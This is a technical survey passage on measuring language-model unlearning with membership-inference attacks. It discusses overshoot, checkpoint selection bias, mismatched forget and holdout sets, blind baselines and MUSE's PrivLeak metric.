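| Epoch | Loss, fast half | Loss, slow half | U-LiRA accuracy, fast | U-LiRA accuracy, slow | U-LiRA accuracy, all | Forget-against-holdout AUC |
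|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.10 | 77% | 93% | 85% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 50% | 87% | 68% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.45 | 77% | 73% | 75% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 2.70 | 96% | 50% | 73% | 0.25 |

Every text is perfectly hidden at some point in the run, but U-LiRA's overall accuracy never falls below 68%. The AUC is closest to 0.5 at epoch 3, when the faster-unlearned half of the texts has overshot and the other half is not yet hidden. An evaluator who chose that checkpoint would report an AUC of 0.48, even though U-LiRA is right 75% of the time, more often than at epoch 2.

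Language models forget real texts at different rates. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that a few people whom a language model had memorised especially well, such as the poet Ted Kooser, were harder to unlearn than others. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the difficulty of unlearning as a property of each text that unlearning algorithms should take into account.

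An obvious remedy is to stop unlearning each text separately. Hayes and colleagues tried this on the random strings. At each step, they included a string in the update only if its log-probability was still above its average under models that had never seen it. They ended the run once more than half of the strings had dropped out. (The paper's text says they used gradient ascent, while a figure caption names training on retained examples. Only gradient ascent fits the description, because the other method does not use the strings at all.)

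Dropping each string from the unlearning run at its own stopping point didn't work. Many strings kept becoming less probable after they were dropped, and U-LiRA was still more than 75% accurate at the end. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to give any random string a high loss, so updates on the remaining strings also affected the dropped ones. A text's stopping point therefore depends on which other texts are still being unlearned.

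Stopping unlearning on each text when its loss reaches the average for never-trained models would not be enough either, because the spread of the losses also matters. Suppose a text's loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across never-trained models, but a precise stopping rule produces the same average with a standard deviation of only 0.02. An attacker who labels losses within 0.037 of the average as "unlearned" would be right about 82% of the time, because losses from never-trained models usually fall outside that range.

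Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, gives each text a target range instead of a single value. The range comes from the losses of similar texts that the model never trained on. Below the range, the method raises the text's loss much as gradient ascent does. Inside it, the pressure largely stops, and above it the method pushes the loss back down. For a benchmark of news articles, the range ran from the median to the 90th percentile of the comparison losses. If the comparison texts are well matched, 50% of never-trained articles should therefore fall below the range, 40% inside it and 10% above it. Yao reports these shares for 200 articles at two steps of a 50-step run:

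| Model | Below range | Inside range | Above range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for never-trained articles | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Step 40 | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Step 50 | 28% | 16% | 56% |
| Step 40, without the downward push | 43.5% | 9.5% | 47% |

At step 40, the share below the range is close to its target, but the losses are much too spread out. Ten more steps bring slightly more articles into the range and push nearly twice as many above it. The downward push helps but does not solve the problem.

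The loss attack also remained very successful, with an AUC on the full data of 0.98 before unlearning and 0.95 at the selected checkpoint. This seems to conflict with step 40 in the table, where over 40% of articles had reached at least the median of the comparison losses. The likely explanation is that Yao fixed the ranges before unlearning began. During the run, the average loss on retained articles rose from 0.76 to 1.67, almost as much as the rise from 0.58 to 1.56 on the forget set. The loss on never-trained articles probably rose too, so forget-set articles could reach the original range and still have lower losses than never-trained articles at the same checkpoint. The stopping target therefore has to be updated by scoring the holdout texts again at every checkpoint.

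### Attacks on retained data at every epoch

Plotting attack success on the retained data can show when unlearning has started to affect more than its target. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, attacked both the forget set and the retain set at every epoch of 30-epoch runs. They tested three unlearning methods on two image datasets and two datasets of customer and hospital records.

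In one run of gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy on retained images had begun to fall by epoch 30. Stopping at epoch 24 would have kept it fairly stable, but the attack's accuracy on the forget set would have dropped by only 0.004. The choice of epoch mattered much more for a simple network trained on photographs of faces:

| Epoch | Attack accuracy, forget set | Attack accuracy, retain set |
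|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 22 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 29 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Epoch 29 looks best on the forget set alone, because attack success is then closest to chance. Tsiolakis and colleagues prefer epoch 22 because they take the fall on the retain set as a sign of damage to the model. But the deleted faces are still easy to identify at epoch 22, so neither checkpoint is satisfactory.

Their results also show a rebound, though probably for a different reason than on PaLM 2. When SCRUB ran on a simple network trained on purchase records, attack accuracy fell immediately to 0.50 on both the forget set and the retain set, then rose to 0.54 and 0.58 respectively by epoch 30. Their attack was trained on ordinary members and non-members, so overshooting should have lowered its accuracy. More plausibly, SCRUB first disrupted the model's predictions in general, and its training on retained data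 then restored them, along with some of the membership signal. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by the forget set's losses, which are above the never-trained level if unlearning has overshot and below it if memorisation has returned.

Another method, SFTC, trains the model to give confused predictions on the forget set. In one run on CIFAR-10 images, it lowered attack accuracy to 0.42. Tsiolakis and colleagues count this as effective unlearning, but an attacker who reversed every guess would be right 58% of the time. In the same run, attack accuracy on the retained images rose from 0.57 to about 0.80, so it became easier to tell that those images were in the training data. In image experiments by Hayes and colleagues, U-LiRA also became more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images after unlearning with a method that combined gradient ascent with training on retained data.

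For language models, the procedure is more useful than the epoch numbers. Tsiolakis and colleagues deliberately overtrained their classifiers until accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on training data than on test data, which makes membership unusually easy to detect. They also say that 30 epochs of unlearning typically ruin a model, and that they ran that many only to see the whole course of the process. On PaLM 2, the random strings reached their turning point after two epochs. The procedure of attacking both sets at every checkpoint works for any model, and on a language model it requires little more than computing the loss on two sets of texts.

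### Unlearning from stored checkpoints

All the methods so far update the fine-tuned model step by step. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, instead use a checkpoint that the developer saved before the model trained on the forget set. Their method, model state arithmetic, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the earlier checkpoint θ_c on the forget set to get θ_F.
2. Take the difference θ_F − θ_c as an estimate of how training on the forget set changes the weights.
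3. Subtract a multiple of this difference from the weights θ of the current model.
4. If retained texts are available, compute a second difference for them in the same way and add a multiple of it.

unlearned model = θ − α(θ_F − θ_c) + β(θ_R − θ_c)

The earlier checkpoint cannot simply replace the current model, because it lacks everything the model learned afterwards.

Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 29 books and then unlearned four of them, using five earlier checkpoints. The results are ordered by how much training separates each checkpoint from the books. Min-K% is the attack score based on a text's least probable tokens, and the last column shows how well the model answers questions about the retained books.

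| Model | Training between checkpoint and books (tokens) | Min-K% AUC | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Unlearned | About 3.5 trillion | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Unlearned | About 1.8 trillion | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Unlearned | About 0.3 trillion | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Unlearned | About 0.1 trillion | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Unlearned | None | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Retrained | – | 0.45 | 0.67 |

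All five unlearned models overshoot the retrained model's AUC of 0.45. The checkpoint saved immediately before training on the books comes closest to that value and preserves the most knowledge of the retained books. The two most distant checkpoints do worst on both measures, but the AUC does not improve steadily as the checkpoints get nearer to the books.

The paper's table treats a lower Min-K% AUC as better and gives the maximum score to anything at or below 0.45. The model at 0.04 therefore gets the maximum score, even though an attacker could pick out nearly all the deleted text by its unusually low scores. PrivLeak, which Rezaei and colleagues also report, does show the problem, at 74 for that model and 15 for the one at 0.37. Positive values here mean over-unlearning, the reverse of the convention given earlier. On OLMo 2, gradient ascent combined with training on retained texts came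 closest to the retrained model's AUC, at 0.50, but retained knowledge fell to 0.45. On Llama 3.1 8B, model state arithmetic had an AUC of 0.52, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.51.

The series does not isolate the effect of distance, because Rezaei and colleagues chose α and β separately for each checkpoint. They picked the combination with the best validation score, which keeps rising as the Min-K% AUC falls towards 0, so the selection favoured over-unlearning. Differences in α and β may explain why the AUC fluctuates.

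Rezaei and colleagues found a similar pattern with checkpoint distance in a test on invented author biographies, using a different measure. They asked another language model which of several candidate answers each unlearned model's answer most resembled. The retrained model's answer was the closest match for 31% of forget-set questions with the most distant checkpoint, 45% with the one about 0.1 trillion tokens away and 42% with the nearest. A developer who saves checkpoints only occasionally could therefore still use the method. It worked less well with checkpoints that had already been trained on the forget set.

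### Choosing a checkpoint without testing on the same data

Unlearning a language model usually produces many candidates. *ShadowBench* (2026) tried five learning rates for each method and saved a checkpoint after each of up to three epochs, giving up to 15 checkpoints per method. It then selected one that no longer output the target's name in response to direct questions and had not collapsed. An evaluator could similarly compute the forget-against-holdout AUC for all 15 and report the value closest to 0.5.

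Choosing the checkpoint where attack success is closest to 0.5 would be selection on the test, because the same data would be used both to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it. Any run that overshoots has to cross 0.5, so an evaluator with enough checkpoints will find one near it however poor the method is. Tsiolakis and colleagues have a related problem, because they chose learning rates according to how well each protected against the attack, then used the same kind of attack to report how well unlearning protects.

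Chance makes this worse. If an attack cannot tell m forget-set texts from n holdout texts, the standard error of its AUC is:

SE = √((m + n + 1) / 12mn)

With 100 texts in each set, the standard error of the AUC is 0.041, so a checkpoint with a true AUC of 0.58 could easily have a measured AUC of 0.54. Choosing the best of 15 checkpoints favours those whose errors make them look better than they are. Because all the checkpoints are tested on the same texts, their errors are partly shared, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

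The simplest protection is to split both the forget set and the holdout set before the run. The model unlearns the whole forget set, but the evaluator chooses the checkpoint with one half of each set and reports the AUC on the other. This removes the bias from choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance, but the AUC is less precise. With 50 texts in each half, the standard error rises to 0.058. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) similarly chose a checkpoint using a small set of responses and fixed that choice before the full evaluation.

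However, a split cannot correct a bad selection rule. In the invented example of fast and slow texts, both halves of the forget set would have an AUC near 0.5 at epoch 3, so the second half would confirm the wrong choice. Rezaei and colleagues used 15% of their evaluation data for selection and 85% for the final test, but their rule still rewarded AUCs below the retrained model's. The target may also be wrong, since Gulati and Wunder found that exact retraining gave an AUC of 0.122 on one benchmark. A stronger test is to choose a rule on one forget set, such as "stop after two epochs", and apply it unchanged to a new forget set. This is also closer to what a company handling a series of deletion requests would have to do.

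The rule should also work when the run is repeated. Yao repeated the news experiment with three random seeds and used the 200-article selection set to choose a checkpoint for each. The selected steps were 40, 50 and 50. At step 50, 93% of the articles were still below their target range with one seed, and 28% were with another. An evaluator who had seen only one of these runs could have concluded that 50 steps were far too few or already too many, depending on the run.

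Attack success on individual examples varies in the same way. Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on one CIFAR-10 image across 100 models that had unlearned it with SCRUB and differed only in the order of the training data. The attack misclassified the image as never trained on in ten of the models, so testing a single model could have made the image appear safe from the attack.

Fixing the seed does not necessarily make a run repeatable. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports entirely different unlearning curves for the same seed and settings when the researchers used gradient checkpointing. This technique saves memory and should not affect the result, and it is unrelated to saved checkpoints. An evaluator should therefore repeat the whole procedure several times, including the choice of checkpoint, and report the AUC from every run.

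## Differences between forgotten and comparison texts

Fixing the selection rule in advance and repeating the run guard against a lucky result, but they do not help if the forget set and the holdout set differed from the start. If a publisher withdraws its political reports from 2023 and the evaluator compares them with sports reports from 2024, an attack may separate the two groups by subject or date. Its AUC can then be far from 0.5 even on a model trained on neither group.

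Many ordinary differences between texts change how hard they are to predict, and therefore their attack scores. A model predicts names and events from its training data more easily than later ones, so older articles look more like members. Texts with familiar topics or a familiar house style also look more like members. Short texts tend to have a higher average loss, because their first few tokens have little context and make up more of the total. If only one group still contains standard copyright notices after editing, the notices lower that group's loss.

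Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by splitting the BBC articles at random, and a bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. But real deletion requests are not random. A publisher, for example, might ask to have its own articles removed, and the evaluator would then have to find similar texts that the model never trained on.

### The critiques of 2024

Researchers first documented the problem in attacks on pretraining data. Few developers publish their training data, so evaluators assembled sets of likely members and non-members after a model's release. The benchmark WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. Attacks achieved AUCs of up to 0.88 on such datasets.

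In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using matched groups of members and non-members. They took the members from the official training portion of the Pile, the public collection of texts on which Pythia was trained, and the non-members from its test portion. Except on computer code, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because the models saw a huge amount of text only about once and because the two groups overlap. In an average unseen Wikipedia article, over 30% of the seven-word sequences also occurred somewhere in the training data.

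Duan and colleagues then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the newest members. The AUC of an attack that subtracts a reference model's loss rose from 0.58 to 0.80 on the largest model, although the model and its training data had not changed.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, showed that such an attack can succeed even when none of the texts are members. On WikiMIA, Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 against Pythia. They replaced the members with older articles from the Pile's validation set, which Pythia had not trained on, and kept the newer articles as non-members. The AUC was still 0.7. When they compared trained and untrained Wikipedia articles from the same period, the AUC was about 0.5.

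Two papers released in the same week in June 2024 describe ways to guess membership without using the model. A blind baseline is a classifier that guesses membership from the text alone. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built blind baselines for eight datasets and beat the best published attack on every one. Their simplest method looks for dates in a text and classifies it as a member if they are all early enough. On WikiMIA, at a false positive rate of 5%, this method identified 52% of members and a bag-of-words classifier identified 95%, compared with 43% for the best published attack.

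Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, applied a bag-of-words classifier to six datasets assembled after the models' release, including two of Meeus's own. They trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. The table compares their results on four of the datasets with the best attack AUCs that Das and colleagues found in earlier papers.

| Dataset | Best published attack | Bag of words | Some telltale words |
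|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.84 | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA | 0.88 | 0.94 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.86 | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, http |
| Research papers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, prove |

On the other two datasets, the bag-of-words AUC was about 0.60. The words that distinguish the two groups in BookMIA reflect a change in formatting, such as "didn't" in one group and "did not" in the other.

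The Gutenberg result shows how hard it is to remove such differences afterwards. The dataset included only books first published between 1850 and 1910 in both groups. But Project Gutenberg had put the non-members online later, after changing its standard preface. For example, links in the preface now ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of every book, which removed most of this material, but the bag-of-words AUC was still 0.89.

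These results show that nobody could tell how much of an attack's success on these datasets came from memorisation, though the models may still have memorised some text. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks that relied on such data and note that researchers had also used it to test whether unlearning worked.

### Matched groups in OLMo-Detect

The OLMo-Detect benchmark of October 2026, in which zlib was the best of 15 attacks, is a thorough attempt to remove these differences. Shi and colleagues built it from the public training data of OLMo 2 in four steps:

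1. Collect non-members from the same sources as the training data, such as held-out portions or documents that the developers did not use.
2. Discard a candidate if at least 20% of its 13-grams (sequences of 13 consecutive words) occur in the training data.
3. Where the developers kept only documents above a certain quality score, take non-members from just below the cut-off and members from just above it.
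4. Search for a set of members with the same number of texts as the non-members, nearly the same total length, and similar vocabulary and dates.

The search in step 4 compares how often each word occurs in the two groups and, where dates are available, the mean and spread of the dates. It sometimes accepts a slightly worse set to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

In the finished benchmark, an average of 5.3% of a non-member's 13-grams occur in the training data. A bag-of-words classifier has an average AUC of 0.50, ranging from 0.48 to 0.52 across the nine kinds of text. The best attack's average AUC of 0.68 therefore suggests that some membership signal remains after matching. Much of that signal comes from curated maths problems, on which the more effective attacks have an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else.

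Some of the remaining signal could come from a mismatch between members and non-members. The non-members passed a filter for overlap with the training data, but the matching does not account for how much each member overlaps with other training texts. If members share more phrases with the rest of the corpus, they would be easier to predict for that reason alone.

Shi and colleagues also made a deliberately mismatched version with the same non-members, but whose members are random texts that match them only in number and total length. The AUC of every attack they tested changed significantly on at least three of seven kinds of text, by up to 0.42. The direction was unpredictable; on academic papers, one attack's AUC rose by 0.28 while another's fell by 0.17. In an unlearning test, a mismatch could therefore make complete deletion look like a failure, or offset real memorisation and produce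 a falsely reassuring AUC of 0.5.

### Pretraining checkpoints as a dividing line

Another way to get comparable groups is to take both from the training data of a single model. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with OLMo-7B in a benchmark called OLMoMIA. The members are texts the model trained on before step 100,000, and the non-members are texts it reached between steps 400,000 and 500,000. The paper tests attacks on the checkpoints from steps 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000, before the model had trained on the non-members.

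The training log records which texts the model had been trained on by each checkpoint, so evaluators don't have to guess membership from dates. The developers shuffled the data before training, so early and late texts should differ only by chance.

Kim and colleagues also varied how similar the members and non-members were. They clustered the texts by meaning, then took members and non-members from the two least similar clusters for an "Easy" version and from the two most similar for a "Hard" one. On texts of 64 tokens, their own attack had an AUC of 0.998 on Easy, 0.51 on randomly chosen texts and 0.47 on Hard. The simple loss attack had an AUC of 0.33 on Easy, which means it usually ranked non-members as more likely to be members than the actual members. The models and the rule for membership were the same throughout, so the choice of texts must explain most of these differences.

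These figures are averages over the four checkpoints. Kim and colleagues expected texts from early in training to become harder to detect, but they found no consistent differences between checkpoints. In the Easy results, the attack was probably responding to the texts' subject matter, but someone who saw only those results could conclude that OLMo remembered the texts almost perfectly for 300,000 steps.

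Shi and colleagues object that texts in OLMoMIA's groups can have similar meanings but still differ in wording, which most attacks respond to, and that nobody filtered the non-members for overlap with the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, add that Kim and colleagues did not test their groups with a blind baseline. *CheckMIABench* applies the same idea to Pythia, using random texts from before and after step 97,000. Four kinds of blind classifier had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.505 on these texts, so the groups appear to be well matched. None of the six attacks tested was significantly better than chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Stronger attacks with many reference models can do better, but Wang, Wang and colleagues did not test any because of the cost.

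The method requires public training data, saved checkpoints and the exact order of the texts. An evaluator who runs the fine-tuning has all three, but can use the method only during the first epoch. Texts scheduled for later in that epoch are non-members at the first checkpoint, but the model has trained on them by the end of the epoch. A series of checkpoints that covers several epochs or an unlearning run therefore needs a holdout set that the model never trains on.

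### One mismatch at different checkpoints

The effect of a mismatch on AUC depends on the model, so an evaluator cannot simply measure it before fine-tuning and subtract it from every AUC in a series. In the Wikipedia experiment by Duan and colleagues, the newer non-members raised the reference attack's AUC by 0.09 on the model with 160 million parameters, by 0.16 at 1.4 billion and by 0.22 at 12 billion, although the gap in dates was the same for all three.

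Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In the following invented example, the forget set contains political articles and the holdout set contains sports articles. Most of the retained articles are also about politics, so fine-tuning makes political articles easier to predict even if the model never trained on them. If the losses in each group have a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, then:

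AUC = Φ((average holdout loss − average forget-set loss) / (0.3 · √2))

The AUC before fine-tuning is 0.59, which is 0.09 above chance. The last column subtracts that 0.09 from every AUC.

| Model | Forget-set loss | Holdout loss | AUC | AUC after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 3.10 | 3.20 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.20 | 3.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Completely unlearned | 2.60 | 3.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
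| Over-unlearned | 2.90 | 3.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The completely unlearned model has the same losses as an exactly retrained model. Its AUC is 0.83 only because it learned about politics from the retained articles. After the subtraction it still scores 0.73, which wrongly suggests that unlearning failed. The over-unlearned model scores the ideal 0.50, although its loss on the forget set is 0.30 too high. An evaluator who relied on the corrected AUC would therefore choose the over-unlearned model.

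Difference-in-differences also fails here because the two groups do not have parallel trends. It would attribute 0.30 of the completely unlearned model's fall in loss to memorisation.

Subtraction would be inexact even if fine-tuning taught the model equally about both subjects. Suppose the difference in difficulty stays at 0.10 and memorisation lowers the forget-set loss by a further 0.40. The AUC is then 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the same memorisation in matched groups. The mismatch adds 0.05 here, instead of the 0.09 it adds without memorisation, because memorisation has already reduced the overlap between the groups.

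Dividing each text's loss by its loss under the pretrained model gives every text a score of 1 before fine-tuning, so the AUC starts at exactly 0.5 and there is no initial difference to subtract. But with this score, Gulati and Wunder got an AUC of 0.122 on BookMIA after exact retraining.

The retain-against-forget comparison has the same weakness, but there the error makes the unlearning method look better than it is, because a high AUC is supposed to indicate successful forgetting. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a high AUC can come from either forgetting or a difference between the groups, and that the standard attack does not distinguish between them. If a publisher withdraws all its political articles and the retained ones are mostly about sport, the AUC may be high before unlearning begins.

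### Choosing comparison texts

The best protection against such differences is to draw the forget set and the holdout set at random from the same pool before fine-tuning. Naderloui and colleagues did this for their language-model test, taking both sets from one collection of Wikipedia articles. They also checked whether the seven-token endings used in the attack had similar wording in both sets. On random splits of the Pile, Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

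Evaluators should remove duplicates before they split the texts. If they remove only those non-members that resemble a training text, the remaining non-members will be unusual. When Duan and colleagues discarded non-members that shared more than 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the loss attack's AUC on medical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.78. Meeus and colleagues later found that a bag-of-words classifier could also separate the filtered groups, with an AUC of 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for computer code.

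Even a correct random split can produce groups that differ by chance. Maini and colleagues saw the AUC of Min-K% vary between 0.4 and 0.7 across random subsets of the Pile. Larger groups and several random draws reduce this risk.

A company that receives a deletion request cannot choose the forget set at random, as a benchmark designer can. But the company can prepare by setting aside a random share of the texts from every source before fine-tuning. If a publisher later withdraws its articles, the ones that the company set aside are a suitable holdout set. This leaves less data for training, and the publisher would have to let the company keep the articles for the test.

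Planted texts are another option for developers who can plan ahead. Meeus and colleagues describe an experiment with CroissantLLM, the model that Wang and colleagues used as a shadow model for the BBC articles. Its training data included sequences written by another language model, and other sequences from the same generator served as non-members. The best attack had an AUC of 0.70 for sequences repeated 1,000 times. For sequences repeated only 10 times, the attack that divides by a reference model's loss had an AUC of 0.54, the same as a bag-of-words classifier.

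In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used more natural texts, including book passages, biographies and court cases. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the pretraining data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters (smaller collections used fewer of these levels). The texts that appear 0 times are the comparison group. Because evaluators know how often each text appears, they can test unlearning separately on weakly and strongly memorised texts. In further models, Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted the texts at different stages of pretraining and found that a model can forget them if they stop appearing in the training data.

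Planted texts may not behave like the texts someone wants deleted. Artificial sequences are often unusually hard to predict, which makes them easier for an attack to detect after many repetitions. A method that removes them could still fail on a news article that overlaps with dozens of others.

When nobody has set texts aside or planted any, the evaluator has to look for comparison texts similar to the forgotten ones. Meeus and colleagues suggest taking members from just before a model's training cut-off and non-members from just after it. For research papers from February and March 2023, this lowered the bag-of-words AUC to 0.53, from 0.69 on their earlier dataset. But Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February ones to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a label used in submissions to a computer vision conference with a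 March deadline. Matching on more features, as OLMo-Detect does, leaves fewer such clues but limits the test to texts for which a match exists. The test's findings may therefore not apply to unusual texts without a match, which could be the ones the model memorised best.

Whatever the source of the texts, a blind baseline can test whether the forget and holdout sets differ, and it takes little compute. The evaluator trains a bag-of-words classifier on part of each set and tests it on the rest. The classifier doesn't use the language model, so one test covers the whole series of checkpoints. An AUC clearly above 0.5 shows that the sets differ, but not how much the difference affects the attack or in which direction.

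An AUC near 0.5 rules out only differences that a bag-of-words classifier can detect. Such a classifier ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "the court overruled the minister" from "the minister overruled the court". It also misses differences in layout or in how familiar the facts are. Any of these differences can affect a language model's loss, and stronger text classifiers can find some of them. Das and colleagues warn that the groups can match on average while a few unusual texts are still easy to assign to the correct group, so the evaluator should check the blind baseline's true positive rate at a low false positive rate as well as its AUC.

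## Testing the measure against a retrained model

A retrained model can show what AUC successful deletion should produce, whereas a blind baseline can show only that the forget and holdout sets differ. The retrained model's fine-tuning data contained neither set, so any difference the attack finds between them must come from the texts themselves, from pretraining, or from what the model learned from the retained texts. Successful unlearning leaves all of these in place. If the attack has an AUC of 0.60 on the retrained model, it should also score about 0.60 on the unlearned one, and a score of 0.50 would be a warning sign.

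### PrivLeak in the MUSE benchmark

Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) built this comparison into *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning. For its news test, they randomly split BBC articles from after August 2023 into forget, retain and holdout sets. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-2 7B on the forget and retain sets and another, the retrained model, on the retain set alone. They then applied unlearning to the first copy and ran the Min-K% attack on both. To compute PrivLeak, the measure introduced earlier, they subtracted the retrained model's AUC from the unlearned model's and divided the difference by the retrained model's AUC. They expressed the result as a percentage and counted values from −5% to 5% as success.

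Positive PrivLeak values mean over-unlearning in MUSE, but they meant under-unlearning in the version described earlier. The sign differs because Shi and colleagues' code treats forget-set texts as non-members and holdout texts as members, so a model that remembers the whole forget set has an AUC near 0. The paper describes the opposite labeling, but its results follow the code. The retrained model's AUC on the news articles was 0.47, which would be 0.53 with the more usual labels.

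The table shows some of the news results. The AUCs of the unlearned models are derived from their PrivLeak values. The last column gives scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for answers to questions about retained articles.

| Model | PrivLeak | AUC (MUSE direction) | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −99.8% | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.47 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2% | 0.49 | 0.0 |
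| NPO | 24.4% | 0.58 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 108.1% | 0.98 | 27.3 |
| NPO with a penalty for changed predictions on retained texts | −95.8% | 0.02 | 45.4 |

Of the eight methods in the benchmark, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model, but within one epoch it left the unlearned model unable to answer questions about the retained articles. PrivLeak cannot detect this damage because it compares only the forget and holdout sets, and a ruined model may predict both equally badly. MUSE therefore measures retained knowledge separately.

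However, damaging a model does not always bring its AUC close to the target. On a second collection, the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent also reduced retained knowledge to 0, but PrivLeak was −25.0%, which indicates that the books were still detectable as training data.

### What dividing by the retrained AUC corrects

Shi and colleagues expect the retrained AUC to be about 0.5 but note that a difference between the forget and holdout sets can shift it. Subtracting the retrained AUC sets the target at zero regardless of that difference. Dividing the result by the retrained AUC expresses the remaining gap as a share of that AUC, but this division causes problems.

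PrivLeak's range is uneven around zero, as an earlier example showed, and its value also depends on which group counts as the members. Gradient ascent scores 5.2% on the news articles, just outside the accepted band. Swapping the two groups changes its AUC to 0.506 and the retrained model's to 0.53, which gives the same model a PrivLeak of −4.6%, within the band.

The distortion grows as the retrained AUC moves away from 0.5. An unlearned AUC that is 0.05 above the retrained one gives a PrivLeak of 11% if the retrained AUC is 0.47, but 42% if it is 0.12. The values are also hard to compare between datasets. Before any unlearning, the model scored −99.8% on the news articles and −57.5% on the books, so a score of −25% represents less progress on the books than on the news articles.

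The measure is also subject to sampling error. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% can vary widely between random samples of evaluation texts. With 100 texts in each group, the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.04, or 9% of 0.47, which is more than the accepted 5%. Using the same texts for both models cancels only some of this error.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a difference instead of dividing. For each of four attacks, it computes 1 − |AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model|, then takes the harmonic mean of the four results. The score treats errors in both directions equally and stays the same if the groups are swapped. But the scale is lenient, because if the retrained AUC is 0.5 for every attack, a model that has forgotten nothing and has an AUC of 1 still scores 0.5 out of 1.

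*Less is More* (2026) reports how far the AUC is from 0.5 and adds PrivLeak only when a retrained model is available. This is practical, but the distance from 0.5 is a correct measure only if a retrained model would score 0.5, which evaluators cannot check directly without such a model.

A model can also match the retrained model's AUC but differ from it in other ways. *GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −0.22% for its unlearning method on the Harry Potter books and describes this as close to retraining. The same unlearned model scored 2.4 out of 100 for reproducing passages word for word, whereas the retrained model in MUSE, which never trained on the books, scored 14.3.

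The choice of attack can also change which unlearning method comes closer to the retrained model. Chen and colleagues found this when they compared SalUn and SFRon, two unlearning methods for image classifiers, under a range of attacks. Under the strongest attacks, SFRon was generally closer after removing 5% or 10% of the images, and SalUn after removing 50%.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a good PrivLeak score can also become a failing one when developers store the model's weights at lower precision. This is a routine way to save memory and involves no further training.

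### Gulati and Wunder's check on the comparison

PrivLeak uses the retrained model's AUC as its baseline, whatever its value. Gulati and Wunder instead use the retrained model to decide whether the comparison is usable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on texts from ArxivMIA (abstracts of research papers) and BookMIA (book excerpts). Both benchmarks label a text 1 if it was probably in a model's pretraining data and 0 if it probably was not.

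For each of three random seeds, they drew 200 texts for the forget set and 800 for the retain set, all with label 1. The comparison set was 300 texts with label 0, which seem a natural holdout set because none were in the fine-tuning data. The attack score is a text's loss divided by its loss under the pretrained model.

Gulati and Wunder compute the AUC on each seed's retrained model and average the three. They use the comparison to judge unlearning methods only if:

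0.45 ≤ average AUC of retrained models ≤ 0.55

The table gives the averages, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 ± 0.003 | 0.473 ± 0.027 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 ± 0.016 | 0.257 ± 0.023 |

ArxivMIA passes and BookMIA fails with both models. Exact retraining left the forget set out of fine-tuning, so failed deletion cannot explain the BookMIA results. An evaluator who expected 0.5 on BookMIA would reject a model that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted texts.

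Another reason to reject the comparison, rather than use 0.122 as PrivLeak's baseline, is that the same amount of leftover memorisation would be harder to detect with an AUC that far from 0.5. If the scores in both groups have Gaussian distributions, a small change in the forget-set scores moves an AUC of 0.122 only about half as much as it moves an AUC of 0.5.

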